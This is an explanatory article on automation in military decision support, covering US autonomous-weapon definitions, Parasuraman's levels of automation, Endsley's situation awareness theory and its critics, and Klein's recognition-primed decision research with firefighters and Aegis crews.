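# Situation awareness and automation in military decision support: what operators lose when machines take over the task

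## Operators, decision aids and semi-autonomous weapons

Military decision support is the use of computers to help soldiers and commanders judge a situation and choose what to do. Radar consoles have done a simple form of this for decades, turning echoes into symbols on a screen. Newer software, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets for attack. Some weapons fire by themselves unless a person stops them. Usually an operator, at a console or in a headquarters, still watches, directs or approves what the machine does.

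Most research on how automation affects operators comes from human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Its researchers ask what a person needs to know to decide well. They call this situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. They also ask what happens to that knowledge, and to the skill and checking behind it, when a machine takes over part of the task. The effect depends a good deal on which part the machine takes over.

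### One engagement, from echo to aftermath

Suppose a ground-based air-defence battery has a radar, several launchers with interceptor missiles, and a shelter where a small crew sits at screens. Something is flying towards the area the battery protects.

In the first stage, detection, the radar sends out pulses and a computer sorts the returning echoes, discarding those that look like birds, rain or hillsides. The computer does this faster than people can. The crew influences detection mostly by setting where the radar searches and how faint an echo it reports. A stricter setting reduces clutter on the screen but also hides small or slow objects.

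The computer then links successive echoes into a track, which records a single object's path, speed, heading and altitude. When two aircraft fly close together or cross, the software can merge their tracks or swap them. An operator watching at that moment may see a track jump and correct the error.

Identification is harder, because a radar echo does not show what the object is or whose it is. The system transmits a coded radio query, and the transponder on a friendly military aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. The software can also compare the track's speed and altitude with stored profiles, such as that of a ballistic missile, and its course with the corridors that airliners use.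 Only the crew can call the aircraft on the radio, ask a neighbouring unit what its radar shows, or remember that a friendly squadron is due back at about that time.

To support the decision to fire, the computer estimates where each track is heading and when it will arrive, checks whether an interceptor could reach it, and ranks the tracks by threat. The operator or a superior weighs that ranking against the rules of engagement (the orders on when a unit may use force) and the consequences of wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire. The crew may have a few minutes, or much less, to decide about a ballistic missile.

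In one mode the operator presses a button to fire at each target, while in automatic mode the crew sets criteria in advance and the battery launches at any track that meets them unless someone intervenes. After launch the machine does nearly everything, including guidance, though on some systems the crew can still order the interceptor to destroy itself in flight.

The last step is assessment. The radar shows whether the track has broken up, and the software may call for a second shot. The crew has to find out by other means whether the object was what its label indicated. This matters for the next engagement because the same software and settings will produce the next label.

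An error at one stage of this sequence can carry through to the later stages. By the time an operator considers firing at a symbol marked hostile, the machine has already inferred that an object exists, that a series of echoes belongs to it, and that it is probably an enemy. The operator may have seen none of the evidence for these inferences.

### What the American definitions separate

Much of the vocabulary for such machines comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject.

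Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can select and engage (attack) targets with no further action from an operator. Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack. The definition includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

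A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense allows the weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. These functions cover most of the air-defence engagement described above, but the operator must retain the decision to select targets.

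A specific target group is a discrete one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and not a general class or a model of tank or aircraft. The battery is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon when an operator presses a button for each target. In automatic mode against "ballistic missiles", it fires at a class, so it becomes a supervised autonomous weapon. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts supervised weapons, such as automatic air defences, that defend crewed installations, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people.

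The categories depend on use as well as on engineering. A homing missile that locks on to its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as able to run a whole mission with an operator supervising. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. The same article describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definitions leave open whether the swarm may hunt for them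 one by one, because the operator selected the formation but the drone's software must now determine whether a lone tank under a tree belonged to it.

A decision support system gathers data, classifies objects or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. The directive does not define such systems and expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that ranks targets and sends the list to a headquarters therefore falls outside these rules, even if a strike relies heavily on the list.

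That gap drew attention in 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software-run "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

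On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The government had published no new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays *The Washington Post*. The January 2023 text was therefore still the public version.

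### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists and academics more often describe the same differences with the word "loop". A human is in the loop when the machine cannot complete an attack unless that person acts, for example by pressing a button. A human is on the loop when the machine will attack unless the person stops it. A human is out of the loop when the machine selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene.

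Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. Its examples of weapons that need no operator after launch include the Israeli Harpy and the Russian V2U. The Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radars. The V2U can reportedly choose and strike targets when jamming has cut its radio link.

These phrases are useful, but they are not American policy. Before the 2023 update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the expression appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not use it either, and calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard.

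The loop terms also don't describe what the person knows. An operator who approves a target is in the loop whether they took two seconds because the symbol is red or spent five minutes checking the track against the radio and the flight schedule. Human factors researchers use "loop" in a different sense. Their "out-of-the-loop problem" is the difficulty people have in noticing a failure and taking over after a machine has been doing the task. Even an operator with full authority over every shot can have this problem.

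### Four stages and ten levels

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

At the first stage, a low level of automation might point a sensor where the operator wants it. A higher level highlights some items, and a still higher one filters out the rest. This difference is important because filtering may hide raw data that highlighting leaves on the screen. Automated analysis ranges from simple extrapolation, such as a line showing where a track will be in a minute, to combining many inputs into a single verdict. At the last stage, the level of automation depends on how much of the physical work the machine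 does after a person or machine has made the choice.

For the third stage, choosing an action, the three researchers gave a scale of ten levels, which builds on work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
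| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Three military systems show how the stages come apart. The placings are approximate, since products differ and most have several modes.

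| Stage | Radar that displays tracks | Software that ranks targets | Battery in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: finds echoes, removes clutter | High: collects images, signals and reports | High: finds echoes, removes clutter |
| Analysing it | Low: computes course and speed | High: classifies objects and scores them | High: identifies tracks, predicts where they will land |
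| Choosing an action | Level 1 | Level 3 or 4 | Level 6 or 7 |
| Carrying it out | None: people do it | Low: people pass the order to a unit | High: launches and guides the interceptor |

Switching the battery from a button press for each target to automatic mode changes only the third stage, which moves from level 5 to level 6 or 7. The screen may look much the same. Yet this one change moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop, and turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

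The ranking software is the more awkward case. It is not a weapon under the directive's definitions, and the human is plainly in the loop because a person chooses from the list. But it is highly automated at the analysis stage, where an object is classified as a missile launcher or a school bus. Small design changes can also move it up the third scale. A list of two hundred scored objects leaves the operator a real choice, but a form with the top target, the weapon and the unit already filled in, which the operator can approve with one click, is at level 5.

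Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that their four-stage model greatly simplifies how people process information, and the stages do overlap in practice. For example, classifying a track as hostile counts as analysis in the model, but if the rules of engagement allow fire at anything hostile, that classification is very nearly a decision to fire as well.

### The interface

The interface is everything through which the machine presents information and the operator gives commands. The display is its most obvious part. Designers decide whether it shows the evidence behind a label or only the label, whether an uncertain identification looks different from a firm one, and whether altitude appears as only a number or with an arrow for climb and descent.

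Alarms are also part of the interface, and the designer has to set a threshold for each one. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer real attacks but gives more false alarms. The designer also has to decide what to show the operator when the alarm sounds, such as a flashing symbol alone or the reason for the alarm as well.

A default is what the system does when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, unsure or on another call, the missile does not launch at level 5 on the scale, but it does at level 6. Software also has less obvious defaults, such as which target is already highlighted when a list opens, or how old intelligence may be before it disappears from the screen.

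The controls for approval and refusal may not be equally easy to use. If approving takes one click, but refusing means opening a menu and typing a reason, the design favours approval before the operator has looked at the target.

The Department of Defense requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are sensible, but they mostly concern the state of the weapon. The paragraph on interfaces sets no minimum time for looking at a target, and it does not require that refusing be as easy as approving.

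## Situation awareness: Endsley's three levels

An operator who has to approve or stop an attack needs to understand what is going on. Human factors researchers mostly describe that understanding using terms from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. She defined situation awareness in 1988 and built a theory on the definition in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995).

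Endsley divides the definition into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant "elements in the environment" within a given stretch of space and time. Level 2 is the "comprehension of their meaning", and Level 3 is the "projection of their status in the near future".

Which "elements" matter depends on the job, so researchers start by interviewing experts about their goals, the decisions those goals involve and the facts each decision depends on. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley listed what the crew of a combat aircraft should know about a threat. The list includes the threat's identity, location, capabilities and likely intentions, how soon it could do harm, and how much confidence the information deserves. Confidence matters because a crew should treat a track marked "hostile" after three independent checks differently from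 one marked "hostile" after a transponder did not reply.

### How people build the picture

Attention limits perception because an operator can look at only one part of a console at a time. Where the operator looks depends partly on salience, as when a flashing symbol draws the eye, and partly on the current goal, which directs the eye to where the relevant number should be. Endsley describes people as switching constantly between the two. An operator needs goals to avoid chasing every alarm, but might never see a new track at the edge of the screen if guided by goals alone.

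Comprehension and projection depend on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. A novice watching a track has to keep in mind its speed, altitude, course and missing transponder reply, combine them, and work out where the aircraft will be in two minutes. Few people can do this with more than a handful of facts, and a question from a colleague may make them forget half of those.

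Experts get around this limit with mental models, long-term knowledge of how a kind of thing behaves. A controller who has watched thousands of airliners leave the same airport can recognize a familiar track and infer, with little calculation, what it means and what the aircraft will probably do next. Gary Klein built his account of expert decisions on this sort of recognition. But the mental model is about airliners in general, while situation awareness is about this aircraft now, so an operator who applies an excellent model to the wrong aircraft can badly misread the situation.

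Goals also affect which model a person uses. An officer whose goal is to protect the ship wants to know whether an aircraft could hit it, and an air traffic controller looking at the same echo wants to know whether the aircraft is on its assigned route. What a person sees can also change the goal, as when the controller notices that the aircraft is losing height too fast and switches from managing traffic to handling an emergency.

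Expectations make perception faster but less reliable. People notice what they expect to see sooner than what they don't, and they tend to interpret ambiguous data to fit their expectations. An operator whose morning briefing warned of an air attack will spot a real attacker quickly, but may also mistake ambiguous data for one.

Comprehension can guide perception as well as follow from it. For example, an operator who already suspects that a track is an airliner knows which transponder code to look for. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley rejected the idea that the levels form a sequence of seeing, then understanding, then predicting, although their numbering suggests one.

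### An unknown aircraft at 30 miles

Suppose a warship's radar shows an unidentified aircraft 30 nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 360 knots, or 6 miles a minute. The captain wants a decision before the aircraft is 10 miles away, because after that the ship may have too little time to defend itself. The aircraft will cover the 20 miles to that point in 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

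At the level of perception, the operator needs the aircraft's range, bearing, speed and altitude, whether it is climbing or descending, whether its transponder has replied, and whether anyone has answered a radio call. The operator also needs the state of the ship's weapons and the age of each piece of data, because the aircraft travels 4 miles in forty seconds and an altitude reading that old may no longer be correct.

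Comprehension means working out what these facts mean together. A speed of 360 knots fits both an attack aircraft and an airliner that is climbing or descending. The missing reply is weak evidence of hostility. If the course follows a published air route and the altitude is rising steadily, an airliner becomes much more likely. The operator has to judge all this against the ship's goals, which include surviving and not killing airline passengers.

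Projection covers what the aircraft will do and what the crew will have time to do about it. Suppose the crew needs 30 seconds to confirm the track and a minute to send a radio warning and wait for an answer. The aircraft is now 21 miles away, and 1 minute 50 seconds remain. If it speeds up to 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, the crew has just over 1 minute 20 seconds. If the air route bends away from the ship at 20 miles, the crew may do better to wait 10 seconds and see whether the aircraft turns.

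Endsley also drew up a taxonomy of the errors people make at each level, which *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reprints and applies to hospitals. On the ship the errors might look like this:

| Level | Type of error | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Data not available | Nobody has loaded today's airline schedule |
| Perception | Data hard to detect | The altitude is in small grey digits among forty other tracks |
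| Perception | Failure to monitor | The altitude is plain to see, but the operator is busy with another aircraft |
| Perception | Misperception | The operator reads 7,000 feet as 1,000 |
| Perception | Memory loss | The operator heard that a patrol aircraft was due back, and forgot |
| Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model | A new operator does not know that airliners climb through this area |
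| Comprehension | Wrong mental model | The operator takes an airliner's descent for the start of an attack |
| Comprehension | Over-reliance on default values | In every exercise a silent aircraft was an enemy, so the operator assumes this one is |
| Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model | The operator has no idea how a pilot is likely to respond to a warning |
| Projection | Over-projection of current trends | The operator extends the course in a straight line and ignores the bend in the air route |

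Failing to comprehend what one perceives can be fatal even when the instruments work. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The crew had entered a wrong waypoint into the flight computer, which turned the aircraft off course. In Endsley's account the pilots noticed the turn after more than a minute and steered back towards Cali, but kept descending. They knew their altitude. Their main display showed the route clearly but no terrain, and Endsley found no sign that they knew how close the ground was.

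### Why awareness is separate from the decision

In Endsley's theory, awareness informs a decision, and the decision leads to an action that may or may not turn out well. She treats awareness, decision and action as separate because each can go wrong alone. The ship's crew may recognize that the aircraft is probably an airliner and still fire because an officer has misread the rules of engagement. They may also mistake an enemy patrol aircraft for an airliner, hold fire, and come to no harm because its pilot never meant to attack.

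Separating what operators knew from what they did helps a navy decide what to fix. If the operators didn't know the altitude, the navy should look at the display or the division of work. If they knew it and fired anyway, a better display won't help, and the navy should look at its orders and training. The result of a single engagement is therefore poor evidence of what the crew knew.

Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorsed the concept and listed the distinction between awareness and choice among the points that deserve discussion. That distinction blurs in combat, where classifying a track as hostile can come close to deciding to fire.

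### Where aviation errors occur

Debra Jones and Endsley sorted real errors by level in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996). They searched for the term "situational awareness" in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and air traffic controllers voluntarily report incidents, and identified 262 errors in the reports they found. Of these, 76.3% were failures of perception, 20.3% of comprehension and 3.4% of projection.

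The most common type of error by far was failure to monitor available data, at 35.1% of all errors. Unavailable data accounted for 13%. Adding another sensor or data feed to a decision aid therefore helps with the smaller problem and may make the larger one worse.

The 3.4% figure doesn't prove that people are good at projection. A pilot who never saw the altitude had no chance to misjudge where it was heading, so errors of perception hide later errors that might have followed. Incident reports are also more likely to record what went wrong than what someone failed to foresee. And the search term picked out cases that somebody had already attributed to a problem with awareness. The study shows fairly well how those cases divide among the three levels, but it can't show how common such errors are in aviation, let alone in an air-defence shelter.

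### Measuring awareness

Researchers have three main ways of finding out what an operator knows. Endsley developed one of them, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The operator works in a simulator, which stops without warning at a random moment, and the screens go blank. The operator then answers questions such as where each aircraft is, which are climbing, and which will come within 10 miles in the next two minutes. The researcher scores the answers against the simulator's record, and the exercise resumes.

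Stopping the task to question operators might change how they behave afterwards, and they might forget the answers while working through the questions. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley tested both possibilities in two studies of simulated air combat. The pauses did not measurably affect the pilots' performance, and five or six minutes after a freeze, pilots could still report what they had known.

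SAGAT also requires a simulator, so researchers cannot use it in a real engagement. It measures only what the operator remembers. An operator who has forgotten the altitude of track 14, but could find it on the screen in a second, scores the same as one who does not know that the altitude matters. Scoring is also harder at the upper levels. The simulator holds the true altitude of every aircraft, but a researcher has to decide in advance the correct understanding of an ambiguous track. Wickens singled out Level 3 as both important and challenging.

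The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, which the psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s, leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and then answers. The delay before accepting indicates how busy the operator is, and the time taken to answer indicates awareness, on the reasoning that someone with a good grasp of the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look.

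This is fairer to people who use their screens as a memory, but answering the question becomes one more task. The question can also improve the awareness it is meant to measure, because an operator who hears "Is track 14 climbing?" will look at track 14. Operators put off questions when they are busy, so SPAM gets fewer or later answers from the moments that matter most. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis comparing the two methods favoured SAGAT. She invented SAGAT and founded SA Technologies, which sells expertise in situation awareness, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

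Self-ratings need fewer resources than the other methods. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, in which operators rate their understanding of the situation (U), the demands on their attention (D) and their spare attention (S), usually on scales from 1 to 7. The score is U − (D − S). An operator who rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and spare attention at 3 scores 4. On a quiet watch with demand at 2, the same understanding and spare attention give a score of 7, because the formula mixes how much people think they know with how easy their task was.

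The more basic problem is that people can't rate their ignorance of something they never noticed. *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)* (2008) examined how feedback from a car affects drivers' awareness of their situation. The researchers found an effect when they questioned drivers about the situation or had them talk aloud. The drivers' ratings of their own awareness did not match these results, and drivers seemed unaware of any shortfall. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, covers many such comparisons. An air-defence officer's statement that the crew "had a good picture" is therefore weak evidence that it did.

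### Does the concept explain anything?

Situation awareness spread from aviation to medicine, driving and the courts, and critics have attacked it for thirty years. One objection is that it explains failures in a circle. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, gave an early version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Investigators learn that an operator lost situation awareness from the fact that the operator responded wrongly.
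2. They then give the loss of situation awareness as the cause of the wrong response.
3. A cause has to be something more than the effect under another name.
4. So the explanation is empty.

Flach thought the term "situation awareness" was valuable as a description, because it draws attention to how people and their surroundings together determine what matters. But he called it a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would hold research back if researchers treated it as a cause.

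Many accident statistics are open to this criticism. In her 2000 talk, Endsley cited a review of 175 military aviation mishaps in which poor situation awareness was the leading causal factor. She also cited her own review of airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, in which it was a major factor in 88% of the accidents associated with human error. But the investigators who assigned these causes already knew that the aircraft had crashed, and in hindsight almost any crash involving human error looks like a case of somebody not knowing something.

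The reasoning is no longer circular when researchers measure awareness before the outcome and independently of it. In one of Endsley's combat simulations, pilots who could report an enemy aircraft during a freeze were three times as likely to shoot it down later. The reports and the kills were measured separately, so the study could have found no link between them. The correlation doesn't establish that awareness caused the kills, since skilled pilots may be better at both. It also doesn't explain why the other pilots missed the aircraft, so researchers still have to examine the display, the workload or the training. Flach's first premise therefore applies to much accident investigation but not to a well-run experiment.

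Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader complaint in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that a scientific explanation breaks a large phenomenon into smaller parts that researchers can observe, and that it can be proven wrong. In their view, situation awareness and complacency meet neither condition. They said that these terms replace one broad label ("human error") with another, that no finding could disprove them, and that people apply them far outside the settings in which they arose. They therefore considered the terms folk models, meaning common-sense ideas expressed in technical language.

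Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whose four-stage model of automation the same critics had attacked, replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They cited a large body of experiments in which researchers had measured these concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, and had built computer models of them. They also argued that situation awareness is distinct from performance and can be checked against the facts. If an operator believes that an aircraft is descending, for example, the altitude record shows whether it is.

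Dekker has not accepted this. He and a colleague have since argued that a popular model creates demand for data about its own terms, so having many studies does not prove that the terms are good. They are right up to a point, since no experiment will ever refute "situation awareness" in general, but researchers can refute particular claims that use the term. If a designer predicts that an arrow for climb and descent will help operators notice a descending aircraft, a freeze-and-ask test can prove the designer wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism holds against "loss of situation awareness" as a finding in an accident report, but it is much weaker against a SAGAT score.

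Dekker also has a moral objection, which is relevant to soldiers who approve machine-selected targets. A Canadian court convicted Karl Lilgert, the officer in charge of steering the ferry *Queen of the North* when it ran aground and sank in 2006, of criminal negligence in the deaths of two passengers. Dekker says prosecutors successfully argued that Lilgert had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness. Researchers had devised the term to help improve displays, but it had become a standard for blaming the people who use them. This doesn't make the concept false, but it is a reason to ask, whenever an inquiry finds that an operator lacked awareness, whether the equipment gave that operator a fair chance of having it.

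### Whose awareness is it?

Other critics accept the concept but think Endsley puts awareness in the wrong place. In *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006) argued that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. They defined it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system".

Their opening example is a fire crew. A handheld analyser detects toxic gas and shows that the level has passed a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the display, recognises the danger and pauses in a doorway. The incident commander notices the pause, infers that something is wrong and pulls the crew back. The retreat depended on both the analyser and the commander, although the commander never saw the reading and the analyser held no information about retreats.

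Stanton and colleagues then studied the operations room of a Type 23 frigate, using the Royal Navy's land-based simulators at HMS Dryad. An observer sat behind an officer, plugged into the officer's console to hear the radio traffic, and recorded gestures and written notes. Many people share the work. Some compile the picture and classify new contacts, warfare officers assess the threats and assign weapons, and the officer of the watch on the bridge can overrule a manoeuvre that looks dangerous. They coordinate mostly by talking over radio circuits.

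Stanton and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers should study awareness at the level of the system, for three reasons. No one person holds all the knowledge the task requires. People and devices with different jobs need different knowledge, so giving everyone the same picture would be wasteful or even harmful. Adding up separate measurements of individuals leaves out the exchanges between them. Paul Salmon, a co-author, and others later called awareness an "emergent property" of the system.

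Endsley answered that this confuses awareness with its sources. A display holds data but isn't aware of anything, and information that the decision maker doesn't have is by definition not part of that person's awareness. She also warned that, under the distributed view, a system might count as sufficiently aware as long as the needed fact is somewhere inside it. Defenders of that view reply that by awareness they mean something that arises as people and machines work together, and that an unused fact in a computer would not qualify.

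This disagreement is partly about the word "awareness". Stanton and colleagues wrote that devices have awareness "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually relevant information", which Endsley could accept under another name. They also did not dismiss individual awareness. Their premises about teamwork are sound, and the frigate case supports them, but those premises don't show that a gas analyser is aware.

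The two approaches lead an investigator to different findings. Suppose that, in the unknown aircraft example, a neighbouring ship has received an airliner's transponder code, but the officer who can order fire has not heard about it. An investigator using Endsley's method would find that the officer lacked a vital fact and would ask why. An investigator using Stanton's method would trace the fact between the ships and find that nobody had passed it on by radio. A navy needs the second inquiry to repair the link between the ships. But the captain has only 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and the information must reach somebody who can stop the missile in that time.

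## How experienced commanders decide: Klein's recognition-primed model

A captain who understands what an unknown aircraft is doing still has to choose a response. The textbook method is to list the possible actions, weight the criteria that matter, score each action on every criterion, and take the action with the highest total. Psychologists call this multiattribute utility analysis, and armed forces have long taught versions of it. In *RPD*, a memoir of his years in the US Marine Corps, Schmitt describes learning one as a new lieutenant in 1981. Officers had to draw up three courses of action and rate them in a table.

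Schmitt later found that nobody around him worked this way. During one exercise, a major on his battalion's staff explained that they wrote up three plans: the one they wanted the commander to choose, roughly its opposite, and one that no sensible person would pick. This time the commander picked the third because it would surprise the enemy, and the battalion did badly.

Naturalistic decision-making is the study of how people use their experience to make decisions in real settings. The psychologist Gary Klein helped to found the field in the 1980s with US Army funding. Earlier researchers had mostly given novices well-defined problems in a laboratory and measured how far their answers fell short of a mathematical optimum. In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, Klein (1997) objected that such experiments left out the time pressure, vague goals and unreliable information that make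 decisions hard in the field. But field tasks rarely have a known right answer, so Klein and his colleagues treat what experts do as the standard, which makes it hard to show that the experts are right.

### The fireground study

Klein's best-known research is about firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back through it, asking what the officer had noticed at each point, what else the officer could have done, and why the officer had acted as they did.

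Klein's study identified 156 decision points, moments at which someone could have acted differently. The officers estimated that they made 132 of these decisions in less than a minute. Klein had expected people under such pressure to compare only two options, but most officers said they had not compared options at all.

| How the officer decided | 29 ordinary incidents | Pumping-station fire | All |
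|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 117 | 10 | 127 |
| Devised a new course of action | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Deliberated between options | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 134 | 22 | 156 |

Recognition accounts for 81% of the decision points, or 87% without the fire at an oil pumping station, which the researchers counted as three incidents. That fire burned for almost a week, and the local crews had never dealt with anything like it. They relied on recognition at fewer than half of their decision points, as one would expect if recognition depends on experience. But they also had more time and decided in groups, so inexperience may not be the whole reason.

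The percentages are less reliable than they look. Officers often couldn't name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers sometimes suggested one that a foolish novice might have tried, and then counted the moment as a decision. A veteran would be unlikely to have weighed such an option. The researchers also didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. However, they asked about deliberation first and accepted another description only when the officer could not report any, so they probably did not lead officers into denying it. The study is good evidence that experienced officers seldom consciously compare options, but a different definition of "decision" could easily change the 81%.

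### What recognition supplies

In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of a workable action and tests it by imagining it carried out. By recognising the situation, the expert knows more or less simultaneously which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what people typically do.

The expectations let the expert notice mistakes. At a fire in a plastics factory, an officer directed the hoses at the source of the smoke. Smoke turns whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the seat of the fire. This smoke did not, so the officer concluded that the real fire was further inside.

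The model has three variants. In the simplest, the situation matches a familiar type and the expert acts at once.

In the second, something doesn't fit, and the expert has to work out what is going on. One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the seat of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot but was oddly quiet. The officer didn't know why, but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought the cue was the mismatch, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together. When there is more time, people try to build a story that explains the odd facts. They may build two or three and ask which is most plausible, so experts compare explanations more than they compare actions.

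In the third variant, the expert understands the situation but isn't sure the typical action will work, so imagines carrying it out. A rescue commander found a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The standard harness fastens from the front, and the commander pictured the crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger everyone. A second kind of strap had the same drawback, and the commander could think of no simple way to adapt it. The fourth idea was a ladder belt, which fastens from behind with one buckle. The commander considered all this in less than a minute and never weighed two options side by side.

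Looking for the first option that works rather than the best one is called satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Its drawback became clear a few minutes later. Ladder belts are sized for firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have worked, but it had never come to mind because firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools.

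Military staffs decide in much the same way, according to Klein's *Strategies of Decision Making* (1989). In a five-hour exercise, an army brigade's planners made 27 decisions, about 20 of them in under a minute, and compared options side by side for only one. To delay an enemy advance, the operations officer first chose a wooded choke point where engineers could crater the road and lay mines. Colleagues objected that nobody could direct artillery there and that mines scattered from a distance don't work among trees. The officer considered open ground only after these objections.

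Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes the model as a blend of intuition and analysis. Matching patterns is fast but sometimes suggests a bad action, so people check the action by imagining it, which is slower. The model depends on the first idea usually being decent, which researchers can test. In *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, a report for the US Air Force, Klein (1997) describes an experiment in which 16 chess players thought aloud over four positions. Grandmasters rated only about a sixth of the legal moves as worth playing. Of the 64 moves the players thought of first, 41 were among those good moves, about four times as many as random choice would produce. Chess is a favorable test, though, because both players can see the whole board.

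### Officers in Aegis cruisers

Naval air defence is closer to the problem of the unknown aircraft. The crew of an Aegis cruiser, an American warship whose radar and computers track many aircraft and missiles at once, fights from a dark room full of screens. The Navy became interested in naturalistic research after one of these ships, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel for *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993). The interviews covered 14 incidents, most of them real encounters with possibly hostile forces. Of the 183 decisions they identified, 103 were about what was going on rather than what to do about it. Kaempf, Wolf, Thordsen and Klein gave a more detailed breakdown in 1996, which Klein summarises.

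Officers made 87% of the 103 judgements about the situation by feature matching, which meant comparing what they could see of a contact, such as its speed, course and altitude, with the kinds of contact they knew. In 12% they built a story to explain what they saw. One officer explained an unidentified aircraft's erratic course by supposing that it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. In several incidents, such stories were the most important part of the decision.

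The researchers also examined 78 choices of action. Officers made 78% of these without deliberately evaluating the action, and in another 18% they imagined how the action would play out. They compared the strengths and weaknesses of options in only 4%, or about three cases. Klein's associates did much of the early research, but others have found the same pattern. Randel, Pugh and colleagues (1994) questioned naval electronic warfare technicians during a simulated task and found that they compared options in only two of 38 decisions.

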